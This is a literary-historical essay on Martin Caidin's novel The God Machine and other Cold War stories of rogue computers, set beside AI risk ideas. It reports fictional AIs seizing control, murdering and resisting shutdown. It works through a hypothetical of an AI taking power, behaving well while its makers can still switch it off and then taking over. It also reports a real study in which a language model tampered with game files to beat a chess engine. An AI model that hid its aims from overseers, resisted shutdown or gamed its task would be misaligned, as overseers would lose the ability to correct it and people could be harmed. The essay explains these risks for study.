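# Martin Caidin's novel The God Machine (1968)

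## The author, the book and its story

*The God Machine* is a science fiction thriller by the American writer Martin Caidin, which E. P. Dutton published in New York in 1968. In the novel, a secret United States government project called Project 79 produces a computer of the same name. The computer learns, gains a hold over the people who work with it and tries to take control of the world. Steve Rand, the young mathematician who programmed it, narrates the story and sets out to destroy the machine. Critics have written little about the novel. Accounts of the plot come from readers' comments, publishers' cover copy and a few reviews, and they disagree on some points, including why the government wanted the machine.

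### Martin Caidin and the book

Caidin (1927–1997) was a pilot who made his name writing about aircraft and rockets. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Caidin, Martin* puts his nonfiction at more than eighty books, starting with *Jets, Rockets and Guided Missiles* (1950). In 1953 he founded the American Astronautical Society, and his firm, Martin Caidin Associates, provided information on his subjects to radio and television. His first novel, *The Long Night* (1956), follows the people of one city after a surprise attack has destroyed a hundred cities. *Marooned* (1964), about the rescue of an astronaut trapped in orbit, was much more successful. John Sturges filmed it in 1969 with Gregory Peck, and Caidin revised the book to match the film, which had three astronauts instead of one.

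In a 1969 review of *The God Machine* for the magazine IF, the science fiction writer Lester del Rey sketched the career of Caidin, whom he knew. As a youngster, Caidin was an avid fan whose letters appeared in the old science fiction magazines. After the Second World War he wrote books about war, flying and space, and became one of the leading writers on NASA. Then, in *Marooned*, he attacked much of what the agency was doing, although he owed a good part of his reputation and income to promoting it. Del Rey thought *The God Machine* similarly came from something Caidin "felt had to be done".

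In *Two by Martin Caidin*, Vineyard (2016) describes Caidin as distant from the science fiction community and most of his novels as thrillers that use science-fictional elements. Vineyard compares his style and politics to those of Mickey Spillane, the author of hard-boiled detective novels.

The trade magazine Kirkus Reviews (1968) reviewed the novel on 1 March 1968 and gave 29 March as the publication date of Dutton's 316-page hardback. Bantam published a 75-cent paperback in February 1969, according to Author Wars' page on *The God Machine*. In the same year, the German publisher Heyne issued a translation by Wulf H. Bergner, which Author Wars' page on *Der grosse Computer* lists at 224 pages, compared with 281 for the Bantam edition. Baen Books reissued the novel in June 1989. Author Wars gives only a 1968 copyright date for that edition, so Caidin probably did not revise the text, though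 the publisher certainly updated the cover copy.

### Cybernetics, learning machines and bionics

Rand's field is cybernetics, a word that had more glamour in 1968 than it has now. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave it its modern sense in his 1948 book *Cybernetics; Or, Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Wiener, Norbert*. The central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the furnace on or off, then measures again. A person reaching for a glass does something similar, using sight to judge how far the hand still has to go. Wiener proposed that one theory could cover both cases. Looking back on the subject in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he wrote that it had "made a certain social and scientific impact".

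American engineers had for years used the word narrowly, for regulators and feedback systems. Soviet and some European scientists extended it to computing and the modelling of brains. Caidin uses it in this broader sense. A reader's blog review, *"The God Machine" by Martin Caidin (1968)* (2021), describes long stretches in which the characters discuss how to build a thinking computer, what its motives might be at a given moment and how its thinking might differ from a human's.

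In 1968, most working computers carried out fixed lists of instructions, for jobs such as calculating payrolls or trajectories, and a programmer had written every step. Researchers had begun to develop more flexible methods. One was heuristic programming, which the SF Encyclopedia explains with chess. A machine that tried every possible line of play would need billions of years, so the programmer supplies short cuts that point it towards the promising moves. The encyclopedia treats this as a kind of teaching, and as a first step towards training a machine to make choices. Other programs changed with experience. At IBM, Arthur Samuel had written a checkers program that used the games it played to adjust how it scored positions, until it played better than he did. The idea that a machine could outperform its programmer therefore had some basis in fact, though only in checkers. Caidin extended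 it to a machine that could work with all of human knowledge.

The novel also discusses bionics, here meaning the replacement of human body parts with machinery. Caidin returned to the subject in *Cyborg* (1972). Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline had introduced the word "cyborg" in a 1960 paper, for an organism with technological implants that would let it withstand the stresses of space travel (Grasso, 2018). Caidin's cyborg, Steve Austin, became famous through the television show *The Six Million Dollar Man*, which began with three films in 1973 and ran as a series until 1978. Caidin wrote three sequels to *Cyborg*.

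In *Cyborg*, the man controls his machinery. The SF Encyclopedia finds in Caidin's later fiction a conviction that humans should and will control the interface between themselves and machines. In *The God Machine*, by contrast, the machine has control for most of the story, and Rand has to reverse this.

### The story

Caidin opens the novel partway through its story. According to Vineyard, somebody has already tried to kill Rand, the first-person narrator, who is growing suspicious. The 2021 blogger remembers the opening as fast, with Rand narrowly escaping "both a beautiful woman and an attempt on his life". The pace then drops and the talk about cybernetics takes over. The account of Rand's recruitment and the machine's construction is presumably a flashback, since Project 79 must exist before it can try to kill anyone. A reader on Goodreads found the book slow to build and gripping only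 in the last hundred pages, which would put the open fight between Rand and the machine in roughly the final third.

Chronologically, the story starts when the government assigns Rand, a mathematical genius fresh out of college, to a secret project, according to the blog review. The cover text of the 1989 edition, reproduced on PaperBackSwap's page for *The God Machine*, calls the effort to recruit the best young minds into government service Project Pied Piper, a name no other account uses. The same text calls Rand "the hottest hacker of them all", which reflects 1989 paperback marketing and is probably not how Caidin described a mathematician in 1968.

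The fullest description of the machine's construction is the cover text of the German edition, *Der grosse Computer*, which is available on Goodreads. Project 79 has been under the strictest secrecy since the planning stage, and the security rules tighten as the machine nears completion. The machine is to be a giant electronic brain with a larger memory than any before it. Rand is responsible for programming it, but even he does not know all the tasks his superiors have in mind for it.

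The builders then fill the computer's memory with what Del Rey calls "everything we know". A speaker in the novel, whom the blogger quotes but doesn't name, warns that much of what the programmers feed in will be wrong, and some of the rest will be distorted or misleading. "The world's knowledge? No one knows what it is." Nobody can check it either, since much of it is opinion. If the computer had to solve a scientific puzzle using everything people know about the Earth's environment, it would "throw up in the programming room", a line the speaker borrows from one Selig Albracht. This is a good objection, and a surprising one in a novel with this title, but the danger in the story comes from something other than the machine's knowledge. Kirkus Reviews reports that the machine can do everything except lie or fabricate.

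According to del Rey, the builders also make the computer almost invulnerable and "totally autocratic" to protect it from human tampering. This precaution later hurts them badly, because the computer's own staff can do as little to it as a spy or saboteur could.

Someone then tries to kill Rand, and according to Vineyard, he is soon convinced that Project 79 itself was behind the attempt. The computer is in a sealed installation and could not have shot at him itself, but it has been gaining control over his colleagues. According to the German cover text, the machine turns people into order-takers and slaves without a will of their own. A 2013 Goodreads reviewer writes that Rand suspects the computer of taking hypnotic control over the other staff. Del Rey likewise writes that Rand begins to suspect the machine is taking over the men who should be controlling it. None of the reviewers says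 whether the woman in the opening scene acts on the machine's orders.

By the time Rand understands what is happening, it is too late for ordinary countermeasures. According to the German cover text, the computer has become independent and controls its surroundings, and only a desperate act can break its power. Rand also cannot know which colleagues still think for themselves, but he finds two allies. Summaries of the novel identify them as a security agent and a mathematician; Vineyard mentions an attractive woman scientist on the project, who may well be the mathematician. In del Rey's reading, the machine is leading the world straight to nuclear catastrophe, although nobody ever instructed it to do harm.

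Rand and the computer then try to kill each other. To win, Rand has to get inside Project 79, past a machine that sees nearly everything, and through what Vineyard calls its lethal radioactive core. Vineyard does not explain the core. A natural guess is that it is a nuclear power source, which would explain the precautions against tampering, since nobody could then stop the machine by cutting a cable from outside.

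Vineyard's summary stops at the destruction of the machine. Del Rey found the device that Caidin uses for the last fight ingenious but contrived, and didn't reveal what it was. A Goodreads reader who first found the novel in a high school library and returned to it in 2011 praised its "good ending", which fits a victory for Rand. The reviewers don't explain how he wins or what happens to the people whose wills the machine had taken.

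### The purpose of Project 79

Plot summaries usually give the project's aim as creating artificial intelligence, but accounts differ on what the government meant to do with it.

Accounts of the novel differ on whether the computer was built for military use. Del Rey, writing the year after publication, was the most definite that it was. He described a master computer that "will handle all our war efforts", and he took the novel's real subject to be a world of growing military power. In the 1989 cover text on PaperBackSwap, Rand also develops the machine for the military. E. R. Everett, a reader writing on Goodreads in 2024, remembered a military project too, but one whose learning computer makes decisions that affect political policy. Henry Spencer, discussing the novel on a space history newsgroup in 1998, instead recalled a computer "built solely as a research project", to which its makers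 gave plausible and seemingly straightforward tasks.

Del Rey's account is the strongest evidence, because he had the book fresh in his mind and was reviewing it for readers who could check him. Cover copy is weaker evidence, because its writers want to sell the book and may not have read it closely, and the 1989 text plainly embellishes the story. Spencer was writing in passing, thirty years after publication, but his account is hard to dismiss because *The God Machine* was one of only two Caidin novels he had kept, and his point depended on the details of what the makers asked the computer to do.

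The two versions may be compatible. If the German cover text is right that Rand programs the machine without knowing all its tasks, then he, as the first-person narrator, could spend much of the novel on what looks to him like research while his superiors intend the machine for military use. A secret government computer project of the 1960s could easily have had both purposes.

Even on the military reading, nobody who describes the novel says the computer commands weapons. Del Rey's phrase about handling the war effort could mean planning, logistics or advice as easily as launching missiles. The nuclear catastrophe he mentions does not require the computer to have its own missiles either, because a computer that can control the minds of its staff might reach the weapons through the people who hold them.

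## Why and how the computer turns on its makers

Readers of *The God Machine* agree that Project 79 tries to take control, but they disagree about why. Some think the computer becomes conscious and wants power for itself. Others think it never wants anything and becomes dangerous by carrying out orders its makers had not thought through. The first reading makes the novel a warning against building a mind at all, and the second makes it a warning against giving a very capable machine a careless instruction.

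### Two readings of the motive

The first reading is more common. The 2021 blogger writes of the computer's "malignant consciousness" and nefarious plans. A Goodreads reader wrote in September 2024 that Caidin portrays a sentient entity with its own motivations and desires, although its makers meant it to benefit humanity. The SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* entry lists the novel among stories of huge computers "with delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up". Vineyard, more cautiously, says only that the computer "may have achieved true AI", a claim about its abilities.

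The second reading comes from a 1998 newsgroup post, *$6 Million Man*, in which Spencer called the novel's computer technology "ludicrous" but thought Caidin had got the motive exactly right. In Spencer's account, the computer remains "a big fast moron", following orders whose implications its makers did not foresee. It does not become conscious or depart from its purpose. A second Goodreads reader, writing in 2013, also described a supercomputer that takes its directives to their logical limit.

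Spencer's reading has better support than a count of reviewers would suggest. He was explaining what set the book apart from a "fairly standard" story of its kind, and readers are more likely to remember an unusual explanation than to invent one. The reviewers who bring up consciousness mostly mention it in passing, in phrases that would fit many other novels. Spencer also wrote before most of the literature on AI risk existed, so he was probably not reading its ideas into the novel.

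On the other side, the blogger wrote at greater length, quoted the novel and remembered long discussions of what a thinking computer's motives might be. Caidin would have had less need for these discussions if the machine were mindless. Rand's narration may also explain some of the disagreement, since a man whom a machine is trying to kill would naturally describe it as an enemy with a will, even if it were only following instructions. The wording of the computer's orders would settle the question, but neither Spencer nor the reviewers give it.

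The two readings also confuse whether the machine is conscious with where its aims come from. A machine could be conscious and still pursue the goal its makers gave it, or try to seize power without being conscious at all.

### How a harmless order can lead to a takeover

An invented example, not the plot of the novel, shows how the second case could arise. Suppose a government builds a computer and instructs it only to maximise the chance of peace. The computer estimates that chance at 50% if it does nothing, 60% if it advises the world's leaders (who sometimes ignore advice), and 95% if it controls them, so it chooses control.

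The makers wanted peace among people who still governed themselves, but they left self-government out of their instruction because it seemed obvious. The instruction is a misspecified goal, meaning that carrying it out literally produces something other than what they wanted. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report on the debate about superintelligent machines, gives a more extreme case. A well-meaning machine that did not understand how much people value their freedom might decide that the best thing for humanity was to put everyone on hallucinogenic drugs.

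Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the makers discover the computer's plan and switch it off before it acts, which leaves the chance of peace at 50%. An attempt at control then yields:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 57% + 20% = 77%

A 77% chance of peace is still better than the 60% from giving advice, so the off switch does not deter the computer. Advice would be the better choice only if the risk of shutdown exceeded about 78%. Removing that risk would raise the chance of peace by 18 percentage points, back to 95%, so the computer has a reason to prevent shutdown. It seeks power and tries to stay switched on because both help it achieve the goal it was given. These are instrumental goals, which nobody told it to pursue.

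The makers might try to fix the instruction by adding a penalty for lost self-government. Secure control scores 95 and advice scores 60, so the computer will still take over instead of giving advice unless the penalty is greater than 35. A penalty of 20, for example, would lower the score for control only to 75.

A penalty slightly below the threshold is dangerous because it can appear to be high enough. Suppose the penalty is 30 and applies only if the computer succeeds in taking control. While the 40% risk of shutdown remains, trying to take control scores 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 50 = 59, one point less than giving advice, so the computer behaves well. If it later finds a way to disable the off switch, taking control scores 65 and it takes over. By then, its makers might have watched it give good advice for years and concluded that the penalty was sufficient.

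Nothing in this example requires consciousness, hatred or ambition. We therefore can't tell which reading is right from the fact that Project 79 seeks power, and a computer of either kind could appear to have delusions of grandeur. The two would differ if power stopped being useful for carrying out the orders, because Spencer's computer would then have no reason to keep it.

### Wiener's warning and a modern test

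Eight years before the novel came out, Wiener (1960) described machines of this kind in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore remain under its makers' control. His counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which surpassed its programmer after only 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

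Wiener's passage on nuclear war is the closest to the novel. He thought governments might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity before it had enough examples. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice every other interest, "even that of national survival". If del Rey's IF review is right about the computer's military role and the approaching nuclear catastrophe, Caidin's plot is very close to Wiener's warning. Caidin may have known the article, since so much of the novel is about cybernetics.

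In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Magic in these tales grants wishes literally, and Wiener expected machines to follow instructions in a similar way. He returned to the comparison in *God and Golem, Inc*, in a passage quoted by Brain Pickings. People who handed decisions to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine" would have to ask it the right questions in advance, without fully understanding how it worked.

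Wiener thought speed made the problem worse. People can in principle work out what a machine is doing, but perhaps only long after the damage is done. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall over because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* remarks on how strongly the article overlaps with discussions on that forum, which has a long-standing interest in AI risk.

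Researchers have since observed AI systems following the letter of an instruction against its intent. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, a far stronger chess program. The models played by typing commands on a computer that also held the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 45 of 122 attempts (37%) and won seven times this way. One method was to overwrite the file that recorded the position of the pieces, so that Stockfish was losing and resigned.

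The researchers told the model to win but did not tell it to play fairly. This is a small-scale version of Wiener's war game, but it is only modest evidence for the danger in Caidin's novel. The researchers had set an almost impossible task and left the files accessible, and in most games the model did not tamper with them. Unlike the monkey's paw, a language model that can explain the rules of chess has plenty of information about what people mean by winning. Its cheating therefore doesn't look like a simple misunderstanding, and a more carefully worded instruction might not prevent it.

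### The machine's methods

Project 79 gains influence over its staff, tries to kill the man who suspects it and has strong physical protection. All three make it harder to correct or switch off, as one would expect from the peace example. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued more generally that, unless designers take special care, advanced systems with very different goals will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Even a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. As Eden points out, the argument is limited to machines that improve themselves and act to maximise some measure of success, and it assumes particular circumstances such as free-market competition.

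The influence over staff is the most interesting of the three, because the people around the computer can act for it and are also the ones who would notice and report a fault. Once the computer controls them, it can act through them without its makers being warned. In Wiener's terms, this gives the project ataxia. Wiener also thought that no servant could be both completely obedient and completely intelligent, and he imagined clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome who must often have dominated their less intelligent owners. Eden describes a later version of this worry from the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, that a confined machine that thinks far faster than its captors could give them "helpful advice" that ends up setting it free.

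The attempt on Rand's life may be part of a plan by the computer to control its own programming, although it looks more like malice and is probably the main reason readers think of the machine as a villain. Rand is the computer's programmer, and Kirkus Reviews describes a machine ready to take over "its own programming and programmers". In the peace example, suppose a programmer intends to rewrite the instruction so that the computer can only give advice. This would reduce the chance of peace from 95% to 60%, so the computer's present instruction would give it a reason to stop the programmer. It would put no value on the programmer's life unless somebody had told it to.

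According to Eden's report, nearly all serious writers on the subject expect the danger to come from indifference of this kind, and regard the idea that machines would spontaneously become hostile as a human projection. People who destroy an anthill to build a motorway don't hate the ants. The comparison does not fit Rand perfectly, since the machine singles him out and tries to kill him, but a machine can target a person without hating him.

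The physical protection is different because the builders provided it. In the peace example, this is as if the makers had reduced the 40% chance of shutdown to almost zero before turning the computer on. Omohundro's argument explains why a machine might seek such protection. Caidin's builders made the more ordinary, and perhaps more believable, mistake of giving it to the machine themselves.

The statistician I. J. Good had considered a much more powerful machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), one that would far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided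 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Project 79 fails Good's proviso without an intelligence explosion. According to the reviews, it holds all human knowledge and outmanoeuvres its staff, but it does not design a successor. It is powerful mostly because people rely on it, cannot easily damage it and do not know which of their colleagues it controls. A machine no cleverer than its makers could be dangerous in the same position.

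### Would subtler steps have worked better?

In 2013, a Goodreads reader described the machine as taking its directives to their logical limit, but found this logic "quite illogical". The reader complained that the machine goes to extremes when something more nuanced would work better.

The peace example shows when this objection holds. Suppose the computer could instead steer the leaders discreetly, with an 85% chance of peace if it stays on and a 10% risk that somebody notices and switches it off. The overall chance of peace is then 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5%, compared with 77% for open control at a 40% risk of shutdown. A computer that its makers can still switch off should therefore steer the leaders discreetly. Once it is safe from shutdown, open control is better, with a 95% chance of peace compared with 85%.

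Project 79 has been almost invulnerable from the start, which gives it some excuse for extreme measures. Its influence over the staff is also fairly subtle, since Rand discovers it only when it is too late for ordinary countermeasures. The attempted murder is much harder to justify. In Vineyard's summary, Rand grows suspicious after the attempt, so the machine creates the opponent who eventually destroys it. A computer that could control the minds of Rand's colleagues could surely have had him transferred to another project.

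A machine that understands people well enough to enslave them should have foreseen that a failed murder would alarm its victim. Spencer's reading partly excuses the mistake, because a "moron" need not be a good tactician. Much of the information in the computer's memory is also wrong, according to the novel, so it might misjudge how a frightened man would react. More likely, Caidin was writing a thriller and needed an attempt on the hero's life near the beginning. Del Rey made a similar complaint about the ending, where the hero has to stage a final fight "for story purposes" and the main theme suffers.

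### Where the parallel with AI breaks down

Hypnosis is the weakest part of the comparison. It gives the computer obedient staff, so Caidin doesn't have to show why intelligent people would cooperate with it. Real people might follow a machine's advice because it is usually right, because their employer tells them to, or because checking it takes too long. In all these cases they could still change their minds, unlike people under hypnosis.

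The machine is also a single object in one building, so Rand can end the threat by getting into its core, though the attempt is extremely dangerous. Modern AI systems are software, and a company can run many copies of the same system in several data centres at once. Omohundro's chess robot would try to break into other computers and copy itself. If it succeeded, destroying one installation would achieve little.

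Rand and his superiors give the computer its tasks, so on Spencer's reading somebody could in principle find the order that went wrong. Developers of modern language models also write instructions, but much of a model's behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text and from feedback on its answers. When such a model cheats at chess, there may be no faulty line for a programmer to find. Samuel's checkers program is closer to such a model than to a computer that mindlessly follows orders. Wiener warned that such learning methods would leave designers without an effective understanding of many of the steps a machine took to reach its conclusions.

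## The novel among Cold War stories of rogue computers

By 1968, computers that take over the world were already familiar in fiction. Philip K. Dick's Vulcan 3, D. F. Jones's Colossus and Harlan Ellison's AM had appeared in the previous eight years. HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, reached cinemas less than a week after the publication date of *The God Machine*. Caidin's computer, Project 79, stands out among them because it holds power in secret, through the people who are supposed to control it.

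### Why writers put computers in charge

The first electronic computers were enormous, and there were few of them. Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* (2000) traces the giant computers of later stories to these machines. Writers imagined even larger ones that did the computing for a whole society in one place, and from there it was easy to imagine computers that governed. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), the central computer holds the real political power and most people have no meaningful work.

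Nuclear missiles gave novelists another reason to imagine a computer that its makers cannot switch off. A missile could fly between the Soviet Union and the United States in about half an hour, which left a president very little time to think. Deterrence also works only if the enemy believes that retaliation will follow, and a computer that is certain to retaliate is a more convincing threat than a person who might hesitate. But retaliation is certain only if nobody can cancel it, so a novelist who followed this reasoning could have sensible people build such a machine.

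Writers also worried about war starting by mistake. In *The Causes of Nuclear War*, Brians finds that a great many fictional nuclear wars start by accident, and links several novels to reports that meteor showers had set off alerts at the US Strategic Air Command. In Mordecai Roshwald's *Level 7* (1959), one side starts a war by accident and the other side's machines automatically continue it. Brians finds fewer wars caused by computer malfunctions than one might expect. Stories about a defence computer so intelligent that it takes control of humanity were more common, and Brians gives *Colossus* as an example.

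According to Science Fiction Filmsite, the computer that controls a military base in the earlier film *Gog* (1954) turns on its makers because the Russians have sabotaged it. Colossus turns on its makers without being sabotaged. Caidin combines the two ideas, since the builders of Project 79 are so afraid of sabotage that they make the machine almost impossible to stop.

### Vulcan 3, AM and HAL

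In Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), governments deliberately give up their power. According to The World Dick Made's page on the novel, an atomic war ends in 1992, and a year later the world's nations agree to give absolute power to supercomputers, which they consider objective and impartial. Only Jason Dill, who runs the resulting world government, is allowed to communicate with Vulcan 3, so nobody else can check what he tells it or what it answers. Vulcan 3 and another supercomputer then plot to destroy each other, with people caught between them. Vulcan 3 fights with flying weapons, the hammers of the title, until its human opponents destroy it.

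Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) begins when it is too late to resist its computer, AM. As Ower explains in *Manacle-Forged Minds*, an essay on AM and HAL, the Americans, Russians and Chinese had each built a computer network during a third world war. The networks became conscious, merged into AM and killed everyone except five people, whom AM keeps alive and tortures in revenge for having been created. AM can prolong their lives indefinitely but can't raise the dead, so the prisoners come nearest to defeating it by killing one another. Two of them kill the other three, then one of the pair, Ted, kills the other before AM can react. AM turns Ted into a blob of jelly with no mouth.

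AM's hatred serves no further purpose, whereas killing Rand would at least remove an obstacle. If Project 79 had AM's motives, it would have little reason to work quietly through its staff.

HAL has much less authority. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which differs in some respects from Stanley Kubrick's film, HAL handles the daily running of a spaceship bound for one of Saturn's moons. HAL knows the voyage's real purpose but has orders to hide it from Poole and Bowman, the two astronauts who are awake. Its basic function is to provide the truth, and the order to conceal it causes something like guilt. HAL tries to cut the radio link with Earth and then kills Poole to hide the interference. When Bowman threatens to disconnect it, HAL panics and kills the hibernating crew members. Bowman survives and removes the units responsible for its higher thought. Ower points out that HAL's designers never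 told it that disconnection was reversible, so it thought it was fighting for its existence.

HAL is a useful comparison for the dispute about Project 79's motive because it has feelings and a personality, yet its breakdown begins with an order its makers had not thought through. Caidin could likewise have written a machine that was both conscious and acting on bad instructions. Kirkus Reviews' remark that Project 79 can do everything except lie suggests another parallel with HAL. If the remark is right, the machine would have difficulty taking over secretly on its own, but the staff under its control could lie for it.

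In both stories, one man defeats the computer by physically getting inside it. The stories came out too close together for either to have borrowed this from the other.

### Colossus

Jones's *Colossus* came out in Britain in 1966 and in the United States in January 1967, fourteen months before *The God Machine*. It is the closest of the four to Caidin's novel and the one critics most often compare with it. The President of the United States of North America hands over the country's nuclear weapons to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. According to CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), the President in the film version explains that this will keep emotion and flawed thinking out of decisions about the weapons. The computer's creator, Charles Forbin, has doubts. Kirkus Reviews (1967) noted that the builders had designed the system so that, once it started,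 "no human being can touch Colossus", let alone turn it off.

The builders of both computers thus protect them from human interference, but only Colossus's government announces what it has done. It has to, because a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it. The same problem arises in Peter George's *Two Hours to Doom* (1958), in which, as Brians notes, the Soviets have built a doomsday device but not yet announced it. Project 79's strict secrecy therefore suggests that its makers did not intend it as a deterrent. Secrecy would better fit a computer meant for planning a war, advising on one, or doing research.

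Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar system, called Guardian. The two governments allow the computers to communicate, and they quickly begin exchanging scientific theories that no human can follow. Fearing for their military secrets, the two leaders cut the connection. The computers demand it back, and when the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. Each computer can shoot down the incoming missile but refuses to until the connection is restored, so the leaders must decide before the missiles land. They give in, and the computers destroy the missiles, though the explosions still kill thousands.

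This blackmail works because each computer controls both the attack and the defence. Its makers cannot sacrifice it to save the country, since without it they have no protection against the missile already on its way.

Forbin then correctly concludes that the computer's power comes from the warheads. He and his Soviet counterpart plan to disable them gradually during routine maintenance. Colossus constantly monitors Forbin through cameras and microphones, so he pretends to be having an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, to get messages to the other scientists. But Colossus detects the sabotage, detonates one of the warheads in its silo and punishes the country by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. At the end, it tells Forbin that people will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!", but the novel's last word is a less certain "Never?"

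Rand's problem is almost the reverse of Forbin's. Forbin knows that Colossus is his enemy, and his colleagues still think for themselves (although one is a Soviet spy), but Colossus could destroy a city in response to any move against it. Rand has to work out that he has an enemy at all, and he can't tell which of his colleagues Project 79 controls. Once he knows, however, he can attack the machine directly. Secrecy protects Project 79 only until somebody discovers what it is doing, whereas Colossus's threat works best when everybody knows about it. This makes Rand's victory more plausible than it would be in Jones's novel.

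Colossus also needs no hypnosis, since fear is enough to make the governments obey. The film suggests that some people support the computer willingly, too. CrimeReads points to a shot of a boy in a crowd wearing a Colossus T-shirt as he waits for the computer to announce the future of mankind, which suggests that people are making and buying such shirts. Caidin's machine takes over people's wills, so he never has to consider whether some would cooperate by choice.

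Project 79 may even have the same goal as Colossus. Ptak (2011), in a long list of fictional computers, describes it as bent on "total mind control to rid the world of the threat of war". If that is correct, Caidin's machine pursues Colossus's goal by a different method, and the plot comes close to the peace example in the previous section. It would also support Spencer's view that the danger lay in orders whose consequences nobody had foreseen. But the evidence is only a single line, which leaves unclear whether the makers set the goal or the machine chose it. It is also hard to reconcile with del Rey's review in IF, which describes the machine leading the world towards nuclear catastrophe. Both accounts could be true if the takeover caused the crisis, but no other reviewer describes such a crisis.

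| Computer | Authority people gave it | Why it turns | How it holds power | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan 3 (1960) | Absolute power over a world government | Conflict with a rival computer and human opponents | Law, then flying weapons | Yes, they destroy it |
| Colossus (1966) | The US nuclear arsenal | Extends its defence task to ruling the world | Nuclear threats and surveillance | Not in the first novel |
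| AM (1967) | Fighting a world war | Hatred of its creators | Physical control of its prisoners | No |
| HAL (1968) | Daily running of a spaceship | Conflicting orders, then fear of disconnection | Control of the ship | Yes, Bowman disconnects it |
| Project 79 (1968) | Disputed: research or military work | Disputed: ambition or careless orders | Control of its staff, and strong physical protection | Yes, Rand destroys it |

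### Reviews and later reputation

*Kirkus Reviews* had praised *Colossus* as "a big subject handled with precision and assurance", but was much less kind to *The God Machine*. The reviewer joked that the computer in the book could not make up a story like this one, although some "leaden" passages read as if it had. The reviewer could imagine only an audience somewhere between the readers of *Argosy*, a men's adventure magazine, and those of *Scientific American*. The reviewer meant this as an insult, but it is a fair description of a thriller that stops for long discussions of cybernetics.

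Del Rey's review in IF was friendlier. He found the prose smoother and the characters better developed than in Caidin's earlier work, and thought Caidin knew enough about both the man and the computer to make their fight a good one. He recommended the book but didn't yet consider Caidin a first-class novelist, and he hoped for a sequel or another novel that would treat the theme more completely. Del Rey also complained that many science fiction readers had missed *Marooned* because nobody had labelled it science fiction. He hoped Caidin's next book would be more "unrecognized science fiction", which suggests he saw *The God Machine* the same way.

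In 2016, Vineyard ranked the novel below *Colossus* and Charles Eric Maine's *B.E.A.S.T.* for thoughtfulness but could not fault it as storytelling. Vineyard had reread it a few years earlier and found that the suspense had aged better than the science. The ranking fits del Rey's complaint about the ending. Caidin solves the problem of the rogue computer with a fight, whereas Jones leaves Forbin with one he cannot solve, and the reader has to go on thinking about it.

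The novel's treatment of women has aged worst. The 2021 blogger enjoyed the book and called its style polished, but found it full of misogyny, with women who are "either servants or sex objects, sometimes both". Rand admits to being insensitive towards women, so Caidin had some awareness of the problem, but the blogger concluded that the female characters behave, at least to some extent, as Caidin would have liked women to behave. Vineyard mentions sex scenes that were fairly explicit for the time and describes Rand's scientist ally as "pneumatic", so even a woman with an important job in the story seems to be there partly for her figure.

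Joseph Sargent adapted *Colossus* for film as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). It did badly at the box office, and Universal withdrew it and released it again within months. Its reputation has since recovered. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the emotionless, arrogant Colossus with the neurotic HAL, and Strange Horizons calls the film underrated. Recent writers treat it as a warning about AI. Hill, in *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic '70s Thriller*, connects it with a line attributed to IBM training material from 1979, that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable. CrimeReads returned to the film in December 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

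The lack of a film to keep *The God Machine* in circulation cannot fully explain its obscurity, because Kirkus already preferred *Colossus* two years before the film adaptation of *Colossus* came out.

### What influence can be shown?

The novel has a small place in reference works on the subject. The SF Encyclopedia lists it directly after *Colossus* among stories of power-hungry computers, and Ptak's list includes Project 79, but these entries show only that the compilers knew of the book. Franklin's survey discusses *Colossus*, AM and HAL but not Caidin. It also leaves out *Vulcan's Hammer*, so the omission is weak evidence of the novel's standing.

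The 2021 blogger compares the novel to *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager connects to a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war by playing what he thinks is a game. Without the modems and the high school girlfriend, the blogger writes, *The God Machine* is "pretty much WarGames", and the blogger wonders whether this was an accident. The two stories are most alike on Spencer's reading of the novel, since the computer in *WarGames* has no malice and is only trying to win the game its programmers gave it. Unlike the novel's computer, though, it doesn't control anyone's mind or try to murder its programmer. It gives up when it works out that nobody can win a nuclear war, whereas Rand has to destroy his machine.

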